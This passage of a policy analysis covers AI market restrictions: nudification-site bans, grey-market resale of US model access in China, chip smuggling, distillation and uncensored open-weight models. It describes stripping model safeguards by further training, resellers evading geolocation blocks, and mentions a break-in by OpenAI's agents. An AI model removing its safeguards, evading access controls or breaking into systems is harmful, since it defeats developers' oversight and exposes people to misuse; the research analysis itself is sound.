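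Lawsuits against particular operators seem to have shifted some traffic between sites. One well-known service received 1.98 million visits at its main address in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Its monthly visits rose by about a million, but the ten-site total rose by only about 400,000. If the service was one of the ten, the other nine together lost visits over roughly the same period.

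### Why small obstacles matter

People with the skill and patience to run a model at home have little need for a website. The Grok episode suggests that many other users act on impulse, and they may give up if a search doesn't turn up a site or their card is declined. Pressure on a few intermediaries, such as search engines and payment companies, can therefore reduce use even when operators are anonymous and live abroad.

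These intermediaries are easy to identify. Researchers at Dartmouth College and Lancaster University examined 88 sites that host such images and found that five companies dominated the supply of services such as hosting, domain registration and email, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Among Infrastructure Providers Serving Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026). *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) first reported the study. But a dominant supplier is a chokepoint only if its customers can't easily replace it. A site can find another registrar or email service in an afternoon, whereas there are only two big app stores and a few major card networks. Refusing payments also takes away the operator's income, which pays for advertisements.

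Search engines matter mostly for new customers. A 404 Media article reposted on Poliverso describes three Bing searches whose first results were all nudification tools. It also reports that X carried over 70 percent of the 410,592 online mentions of such tools that researchers collected from 2020 to 2025, many apparently from bots. According to ISD, 52.4 percent of traffic to the ten largest sites came from direct visits, such as those by people who typed or saved the address. Removing the sites from search results would not immediately stop these people.

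The ban could still reduce the number of users over time. If a site lost every visitor who doesn't come directly, and a fifth of its direct visitors lost interest each month without being replaced, its traffic would fall at once to 52 percent of its old level and to about 14 percent after six months. Some newcomers would still hear of the site from friends or on X, so the actual decline would be slower.

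Search records can also remain after the sites are gone. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That figure includes more than fake images, since only eight members, all women, appeared in images still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. For 26 members, search engines still listed records from domains that no longer existed.

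Shultz and colleagues recommend that search engines delete all results for a domain once authorities seize it, and that app stores, payment firms, hosts and registrars be legally required to check whom they serve. They also want the nudifier ban to cover gateway sites, which may not supply any AI system themselves. The EU's ban doesn't directly require payment companies to do anything. The British offence comes closer to imposing such a duty, because a host that knows it is storing such a tool and leaves it online can lose its defence.

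### Whether a ban only moves the activity

Opponents of such bans can argue that customers will move to worse sites in countries that ignore European law. A ban still reduces total harm if the share of activity that continues, multiplied by the harm per image relative to before the ban, is below 1. For example, if the new sites did 1.5 times as much harm per image, the ban would help as long as less than two-thirds of the activity continued.

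For chatbots, m can be large, because a user may leave a company with a safety team for one without. Nudification sites had few safeguards, and only two of the 163 accessible from Britain checked ages, so a customer who moves to an illegal site probably does about as much harm as before. An illegal site might be more likely to keep or publish the photographs, which would raise m somewhat. For the model-sharing site, if one model in seven came back, each returning model would have to do seven times as much harm as before to cancel the benefit.

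However, counting the users who stop may overstate a ban's effect, because a committed minority may account for most of the use, as with drugs and Character.AI, and those users are the least likely to stop. The number of victims might still fall faster than the number of images if casual users mostly target people they know and committed users make many images of the same celebrities. The evidence on displacement is not detailed enough to test that.

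The European ban has been in force for only three days, since December 2 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that most of the biggest sites were still accessible that day in at least two EU countries. This provides a baseline, but it is too early to measure the ban's effect. A researcher could compare visits from EU countries with visits from similar countries that have no such ban, as economists did with Italian programmers. The comparison could exaggerate the fall in European use, because Europeans who connect through a VPN would appear to be visiting from elsewhere.

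## Resold access to US models and chips in China

Grey-market sellers in China mostly trade in access to American AI models and the Nvidia chips that developers use to train and run them. These products remain lawful and popular elsewhere, unlike nudification services, which no supplier may lawfully sell in the EU. The resellers Feldman described sell model access. A resold model stays on its developer's servers, while a smuggled chip has to cross a border, and their prices have moved in opposite directions.

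### Who cuts off supply

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse customers in China under their own terms of service. Programmers normally send requests to these companies' models through a paid software connection called an API (application programming interface). OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from unsupported countries, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies that are majority-owned from such countries, even if they operate elsewhere. American law does not generally require these restrictions. The Commerce Department does not treat API access to a model as a controlled export, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

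China also restricts supply by requiring generative AI services offered to the public to meet government rules, in force since 2023. For many chatbots, these include a security assessment and registration. A reseller of American models in China therefore usually breaks both the developer's contract and Chinese rules.

The US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Trump administration has since relaxed controls on the more powerful H200 and put a 25 percent tariff on it.

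Washington has tightened the rules on sales outside China. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing Venture Capital, reports that since May 31, 2026, any buyer with a Chinese parent company has needed a licence, wherever it is based. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports a further licence requirement for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

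### Why people buy resold access

Chinese users have lawful alternatives, some of them very good, but programmers and academics at several institutions told WIRED that they preferred Anthropic's Claude for writing code and were eager to try each new version (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*). Researchers also want access because a paper that compares AI models looks incomplete without the leading American ones.

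Price also drives demand for resold access. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers price their APIs for companies, which makes them expensive for students. The sellers they tested also offered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which customers in China can buy directly. Some buyers must therefore want a lower price or the convenience of a single account, and lifting the American bans would not remove that demand.

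Nobody has counted the customers for resold access to US models in China, but CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese online marketplaces had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One reselling company lists the cost of account bans among its ordinary operating expenses. Such a company loses a little money when a developer closes an account, then opens another.

Resold access can cost less than the lawful product, although Becker and colleagues' model predicts that a ban raises the price. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found prices as low as a tenth of the official rate. Qian attributes the low prices to stolen credentials, cheaper models sold under a famous name, and the sale of customers' prompts and the answers as training data. The sellers'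 costs are low because someone else bears them, and customers may get lower quality and less privacy.

### Testing whether buyers get the model they pay for

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, audited this market in late 2025. They started with papers with public code from two 2024 AI conferences. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 relied on at least one unofficial seller. They then searched other public code for the same sellers and eventually found 17 sellers and 187 papers that used them, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places where developers restrict access, such as China.

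The researchers tested eight models from each of three popular sellers, 24 products in total. To identify the model behind each product, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with a database of how known models respond. Eleven of the 24, or 46 percent, matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but answered quite differently from the official version.

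In a trial with six products whose true models the researchers knew, the method was right 96 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest products would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain eleven failures. A second statistical test, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, gave broadly similar results.

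Four of the eleven failures matched a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so a failure did not always mean a weaker substitute. Only three of the 18 American products matched a clearly weaker model. The DeepSeek products did worse, with four of the six failing.

Two sellers' versions of GPT-5 most closely resembled a small Chinese open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. A model that small should have scored much lower. The identification test may have matched them to the closest model in its database when the true substitute was something else.

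Zhang and colleagues also compared the products' scores with those of the official versions on science, mathematics, medical and legal questions.

| Seller | Products that failed the identity test | Average shortfall, science and mathematics | Average shortfall, medicine and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 8 | 9.8 points | 17.0 points |
| Second | 2 of 8 | 2.6 points | 15.7 points |
| Third | 4 of 8 | 6.5 points | 14.8 points |

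The largest shortfall was in medicine. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84 percent of questions from a medical licensing exam correctly through the official service and about 37 percent through each of the three sellers. All three had passed the identity test for this model, so a buyer could confirm the model's identity and still get much worse answers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers supplied the real model but limited how much it could reason, which would save money. The sellers' scores were so similar that they probably had a common cause, but the audit could not establish one.

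When the researchers tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, the resold versions were sometimes more harmful than the official ones and sometimes less. The earlier example of a ban assumed that grey-market supply was 1.5 times as harmful per user as lawful supply. This audit gives little support for that assumption when it comes to dangerous answers, but it does support it for errors, at least where people rely on the answers for medical or legal decisions.

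Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy across the 24 products, although with so few products they could have missed a modest one. Economists call a market where sellers know the quality of a product and buyers don't a market for lemons. Honest sellers in such a market struggle to charge enough for genuine products. Buyers are also unlikely to get refunds, because individuals who did not disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the paper appeared.

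People who never bought access may also be misled, because a result that one of the 187 papers reports for GPT-5 may have come from another model. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers test these services before and during use and disclose that use in their papers. They also suggest that developers offer academic discounts and sponsored access where the law allows, which would be a form of channelling.

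### How many chips get through

Analysts measure smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two approaches. One adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by their likely sales. Their medians are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but both approaches depend partly on the same press reports.

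Estimates of how many chips have been diverted depend most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If every allegation were true, a rate of 80 percent would imply about 350,000 H100-equivalents and a rate of 10 percent about 2.8 million. Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of the alleged total. One of them rests on reports that a cloud company's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported, and the missing chips may not have gone to China.

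CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were diverted to China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it warns that sellers' claims are unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says its findings from public records almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

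Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from one trading partner in 2024 and 2025, while that country recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of over $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, but customs records often differ between countries for innocent reasons.

### The prosecutions

The largest American case involves servers made by Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors allege that people linked to the company sold $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent many of them on to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in the spring of 2025. A contractor pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that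 the company's co-founder, whom prosecutors have also charged, denies wrongdoing.

| Case | Alleged value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Servers made by Super Micro | $2.5 billion, at least $510 million of it to China | One guilty plea, October 2026; co-founder denies the charges |
| Owner of a Californian technology company | More than $300 million | Indicted, October 2026 |
| Smuggling network, October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | Broken up by December 2025 |

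The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes the second case, and Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the third. Each is far larger than the cases of a few chips in a suitcase that the press sometimes reports.

Nvidia could become a chokepoint in enforcement because it makes most of the smuggled chips. In November 2026, 15 national security and AI policy experts wrote to the Justice Department asking it to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after learning that they were diverting chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. The letter does not establish that Nvidia knew of the diversion.

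### Estimating the leak share

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would make smuggled chips about a third of all the AI computing power in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a larger total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, partly because it counts computers abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. Smuggled chips would be about 24 percent of that total.

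Neither fraction is a leak share, because Chinese companies have far less computing power than they want and their total is a poor measure of demand. It would be better to compare with what they would have bought if the United States had never imposed controls, but nobody can observe that. Epoch AI calculates that 660,000 is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, which puts the world total near 22 million. The table gives the leak share for three assumptions about how much of the world total China would have bought.

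| China's assumed share without controls | 290,000 smuggled | 660,000 smuggled | 1.6 million smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 13 percent | 30 percent | 73 percent |
| 15 percent | 9 percent | 20 percent | 48 percent |
| 25 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent | 29 percent |

On the middle assumption, China would have bought 3.3 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling supplied about 20 percent of that. Displacement to permitted imports and Chinese-made chips supplied roughly 1.2 million, or 36 percent. Chinese companies went without the remaining 44 percent, although remote access to foreign data centres filled part of the gap. Only one figure in the table exceeds the roughly 60 percent that economists estimate for alcohol in the later years of Prohibition. Chips are harder than whisky to smuggle in the necessary quantities, and one American company designs most of the chips that smugglers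 want.

The controls have raised prices, as the economic model predicts. Epoch AI lists one deal in which buyers paid $103 million for chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, and another in which they paid $230 million for chips worth $180 million. Reselling controlled chips is not illegal within China, so part of the extra cost probably comes from getting them out of lawful supply chains.

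Legal sales also seem to draw buyers away from smugglers. After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall, though Epoch AI cautions that it may have recovered when China blocked H20 imports. H200 sales should provide a bigger test. According to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, CNAS estimated that the American rules would permit sales equivalent to about 900,000 H200s, which is more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. If demand for smuggled chips stayed high after sales on that scale, it would be because buyers wanted chips newer than the H200 or wanted to avoid official scrutiny.

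### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do it lawfully, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary's developers. A company that copies a model this way doesn't need to steal the weights, and it uses the American developer's computers to generate its training data.

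Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, together held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Epoch AI estimated that one stage of training DeepSeek's R1 model used 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of the extracted amount would be larger "by orders of magnitude", but by these estimates it would be about 8 to 21 times as large.

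The accusations come from American companies that compete with the accused and want government help. CNAS treats the attribution as reliable but accepts that nobody can measure how much the copying improved Chinese models. A direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and need data that only the Chinese companies have. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, where copying may be easiest, but Chinese developers might also have concentrated on those subjects because they are commercially useful.

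CNAS also argues that the companies would not spend so much effort on copying if it did not work. This is weak evidence that the benefit is large, because at grey-market prices the answers may be cheap enough to buy even for a small improvement.

The copying and the ordinary resale market support each other. According to CNAS, students and programmers who buy access keep the resellers in business, and their everyday requests make the copying harder to spot. A ban on ordinary users therefore makes it harder to detect the people developers most want to stop. Giving some of those users lawful access might shrink the resale market, but copiers could also collect answers through lawful accounts.

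CNAS recommends that American companies share warning signs with each other and that the government sanction foreign resellers and, if necessary, the Chinese developers. It also supports two bills in Congress, one of which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology. These measures target a limited number of companies and would do little about software that anyone can use to set up a new reselling service.

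### Whether leaky controls are worth having

One view is that chip controls can succeed even if some chips get through, because they make computing power scarcer and more expensive for China's developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that their share had declined. Including Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips raises the share to about 8 percent. Domestic substitutes are still far behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

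Chinese developers are also at a disadvantage when they use domestic chips, because the software for them is less reliable, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In August 2026, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) cited an Epoch AI comparison that put Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones. The controls don't account for all of that gap, since American companies also have more money and were ahead before the controls began.

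The opposing view is that leaky controls encourage China to replace American technology without keeping China from the frontier. Chatham House argues that developers can now improve models through better algorithms as well as more hardware, and cites DeepSeek's cheap, capable models as an example. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls can buy time but doubts that they can still determine who leads. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Gomes argues that when governments restrict access without providing a supervised alternative, demand moves to places with weak oversight, as it has with resold models.

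DeepSeek is a less clear example of home-grown substitution than Chatham House suggests. If Anthropic's allegations are correct, DeepSeek's later progress depended partly on American models. Crediting all of it to the company's own ingenuity would then exaggerate how much the controls pushed Chinese developers to innovate.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Computing power limits how many large models a country can train and how many users it can serve, and the controls seem to matter a great deal for both. Downloads show which models other people choose to build on, and a country can lead in downloads with models that are several months old. An American official should give more weight to computing power if the goal is to delay a Chinese military capability, and to downloads if the goal is to have the rest of the world rely on American technology.

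They also disagree about what China would have done without the controls. If it would have bought Nvidia chips indefinitely, the controls created Huawei's protected market. But when the United States allowed H20 sales again in 2025, China restricted them. Beijing evidently wanted its companies to depend less on American chips even when they could buy them legally. The earlier controls may have caused this preference, in which case relaxing them now would not undo it. Selling China more H200s would then relieve its shortage of computing power without stopping its effort to replace American chips.

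## Open-weight models as a substitute for restricted services

A Chinese programmer who buys resold access to Claude loses it when Anthropic closes the reseller's account, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can use it without an account. Open-weight models are therefore an obvious fallback when a company withdraws a service or a government restricts one. How much of the service they replace depends on what the person used it for.

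### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in that model, it could publish a corrected version, but people could keep using and sharing the faulty one. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 worldwide in June 2026, which it could not have done if it had published the weights.

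The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people ask it or close an abuser's account. Users can leave out any filter that comes with the model, because it is a separate program. They can also train the model further until it stops refusing requests. Casper and colleagues believe that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make them harder to remove. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current rules are not equipped for these risks and looks for a path between fully open and fully closed release.

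Removing a model from the main websites still has some effect, because new users then have more trouble finding it. People who run their own models also tend to switch to a better one as soon as it appears, so an old model may have few users left even though nobody can withdraw it. It keeps the abilities it had at release, though, and for some purposes those will always be enough.

### The supply of uncensored models

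For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and examined everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It used an AI model to sort the 17,727 results. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original.

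Compression lets a model fit on an ordinary computer by storing each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. About 41 percent of the uncensored models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that many laptops can run.

More than 1,000 accounts produced original models, and 61 percent of them published only one. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of the copies. 10a Labs therefore calls the copying stage the narrowest point in the supply chain. It may not be much of a chokepoint, however, because much of the copying is semi-automated and others could probably take it over. One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They write that copies of its 936 models persist elsewhere, but it would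 take a second search to find out how many.

The copies are also spread unevenly around the average of 2.4 per model. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, an average of more than nine each, while the remaining originals averaged about two. The models in demand are thus the hardest to remove one by one. But all the counted copies were on Hugging Face, which could delete them all. The models could then survive only on other websites and people's own computers, which the count does not cover.

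No person checked the AI model's sorting decisions, and 10a Labs did not measure how many uncensored models its search missed. Counts of model pages are also a poor measure of use. A page may have thousands of visitors or none, and one person may download the same model in several sizes.

Uncensored models may not always comply with unsafe requests, either. An earlier study that 10a Labs cites found that they complied with 74 percent.

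### Why easy installation mattered more than new models

The same researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. General uncensored chatbots were the largest group, at 37 percent, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing at 16 percent each. They classed 25 percent of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or hacking. They called the rest ambiguous because their functions could serve lawful or harmful ends.

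These applications averaged about seven GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. Most are probably small personal projects. They may still have more users than their star counts would indicate, because 110 of them mention a messaging service, where people can chat with an uncensored model without installing anything.

New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, with the increase speeding up in mid-2025. The supply of models surged later, in November, when new software automated altering them and the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338. So the surge in supply can't explain the earlier increase in applications.

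10a Labs connects the growth in applications to the spread of a service that lets developers install a model with a single command. About 43 percent of the applications mention that service in their instructions, while 14 percent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of models powers 30 percent of the applications, mainly because the service offers it by default.

This fits the economic model of a ban, in which buyers weigh the effort of getting a product as well as its price. Suppose someone expects to run a model at home for a year and values it at $10 a month, or $120 in total. They won't spend a weekend installing it if they value that weekend at $200, but they will spend ten minutes. Making installation easier brings in many such users, whereas the 3,000th uncensored model adds almost nothing for anyone who already has a good one.

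The timing is not proof, because AI coding tools made all kinds of applications easier to write in 2025, and 10a Labs did not compare its figures with the growth of ordinary applications. Still, the pattern suggests that restricting convenient distribution could reduce casual use, even if every model remained available to people willing to look for it.

### Why people run their own models, and why many don't

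Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

Control and privacy were recurring motives. One member complained that unannounced changes to a commercial model had broken their work, which can't happen with a model stored on one's own computer. A member who used AI in therapy needed a local model to protect patients' privacy, and another did not want to send data to "some American company that's getting rich off my data".

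Members also disliked refusals, which one member compared to a knife too dull to cut. They used uncensored models to write horror stories and for erotic role-play, which some defended as safer than conventional pornography. Replika's removal of erotic role-play or ChatGPT's content rules would give these people a reason to switch to such models. Refusals can also lead professionals to use open-weight models. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because hosted models had blocked the work.

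The forum's members also gave reasons to prefer commercial services. Open models were difficult to install, with instructions scattered across many projects, and were generally less capable and worse at many languages. Commercial services handled very long documents more cheaply.

Running a model at home is cheap for someone who already has a suitable computer or has a great deal of text to process. One member had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest commercial seller, but the $20 excludes the price of the computer. At a saving of $380 per 8 billion tokens, a $4,000 machine pays for itself after about 84 billion tokens, far more than one person is likely to use in conversation. Another member calculated that new Apple hardware would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself compared with OpenAI's prices.

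Some forum members predicted that removing models from trusted websites would create a black market with less secure sources. This is plausible, since a stranger's file could contain malicious code, but nobody has yet tested it with a broad removal. The forum attracts enthusiasts, who find installation easier than most people do and care more about control. Its posts show the range of motives but not how common each one is. The data end just as DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American models of the time.

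### Open and closed models grew together

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026), an economist at Italy's central bank, examined what followed the release of R1 and the July 2026 release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Taboga estimated model use from data on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models through one account.

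| Week beginning | All use, trillions of tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64 percent |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62 percent |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23 percent |

Use of the four companies' closed models grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months, even as their share fell by almost two-thirds, so open models did not simply take over existing work. Much of the growth came from new work, especially automated agents that use enormous numbers of tokens. The table can't show how much use open models took from closed ones, because closed models might have grown even more without the competition and OpenRouter itself was expanding quickly.

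Customers were slow to leave closed models. According to a study that Taboga cites, closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that performed about 90 percent as well. Taboga attributes this partly to switching costs. A company that moves has to rebuild its connections to other software, rewrite instructions tuned to the old model and test everything again. An individual loses saved conversations and the personal details the chatbot stored from them.

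A large enough saving can outweigh these drawbacks. The American startup Lindy spent more on Anthropic's models than on payroll for its more than two dozen employees, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Lindy moved all its traffic to a DeepSeek model that its chief executive said was ten times cheaper.

Few people could run the strongest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, even compressed to 4 bits per parameter, would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Most users would have to reach it through someone else's servers, and its developer, Moonshot, had to pause new subscriptions within days of its release because it had run out of capacity.

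### Where the 45 percent figure comes from

A widely quoted figure in the American debate about Chinese models is that they carry about 45 percent of tokens on OpenRouter. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* gives 45 to 46 percent of "enterprise API tokens" on the platform. The figure comes from a CNBC article of July 7, 2026, based on OpenRouter's data. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of that article, Chinese models had received more than 30 percent of American companies' tokens every week since February 8, with a peak of 46 percent. Their share in the first half of 2025 was 4.5 percent. The quoted figure is thus the peak week, not the average. The upward trend was real, though, and a later eWeek headline, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, puts the share at 60 percent.

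TBPN Digest (2026) estimates that OpenRouter handles roughly 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens and notes that customers of OpenAI or Google usually connect to those companies directly. People who use a marketplace are also more likely to be comparing prices. Dataconomy reports that free promotions have inflated some models' volume and that programming accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's tokens by the end of 2025. OpenRouter's data therefore reflects the choices of cost-conscious programmers much better than those of hospitals, banks or ordinary chatbot users.

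Chinese open models' share of spending can be much smaller than their share of tokens. An OpenRouter analyst told CNBC that these models were 60 to 90 percent cheaper than the leading American ones. At those prices, a 46 percent share of tokens would be only 8 to 25 percent of spending if all the other tokens went to the leading American models.

But OpenRouter's data also omit a good deal of Chinese-model use, because a company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers sends nothing through the platform. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models this way, for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use would not appear in sales figures either.

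### The case for restricting Chinese models

Kimi K3 made this use a political issue. On July 22, six days after its release, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built it by copying Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made the fullest argument for acting, in a joint report with the House's select committee on China. The committees compare open-weight models with telecoms equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. An AI model would be harder to trace, because a company can download it once, adapt and rename it, and build it into products without disclosing where it came from. On this view, a restriction is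 cheapest before businesses come to depend on the models.

DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. This supports the committees' claim that dependence is costly, but removing Huawei's equipment took years. The committees also warn that Beijing may restrict foreign access to its best models. Such restrictions would affect only future releases, because neither China nor the United States can recall a published model.

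The committees' strongest evidence concerns hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind at hacking. Five months is not much less than six, but the episode shows that withholding a capability can stop working within months. Restricting American companies would do little about Chinese models. The committees cite public reports that an attacker used a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks, and an American ban would not have bound that attacker.

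### The case that a ban can't be enforced

Some officials considered using the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of organisations to which American companies may not export certain goods without a licence. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains that listing Chinese laboratories would not block American access to their technology, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that listing would effectively block access, but Zhipu was already on the list when it released the model that alarmed the committees.

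Congress or the president could try to ban open model weights. But the law that gives the president emergency powers over foreign commerce exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Open Source For You, calls a ban "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available, and says it could raise free-speech issues.

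These objections are strongest for individuals and for copies that already exist. Airbnb and DoorDash have lawyers, auditors and shareholders, and would probably stop using a model that Congress had outlawed. A ban could greatly reduce use by large American companies while hardly affecting hobbyists and criminals, whose hacking worries the committees more. It would also do little about uncensored models, since 57 percent of those in the 10a Labs count came from Western models and 38 percent from Chinese ones.

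Opponents also argue that a ban would be harmful even if it worked. Schnapper-Casteras points to a survey by the startup investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and, according to Lawfare, over 230 others signed a letter defending open weights. Many of the defenders would profit from the models' success. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them, and Schnapper-Casteras is a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

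### Procurement rules and duties on hosts

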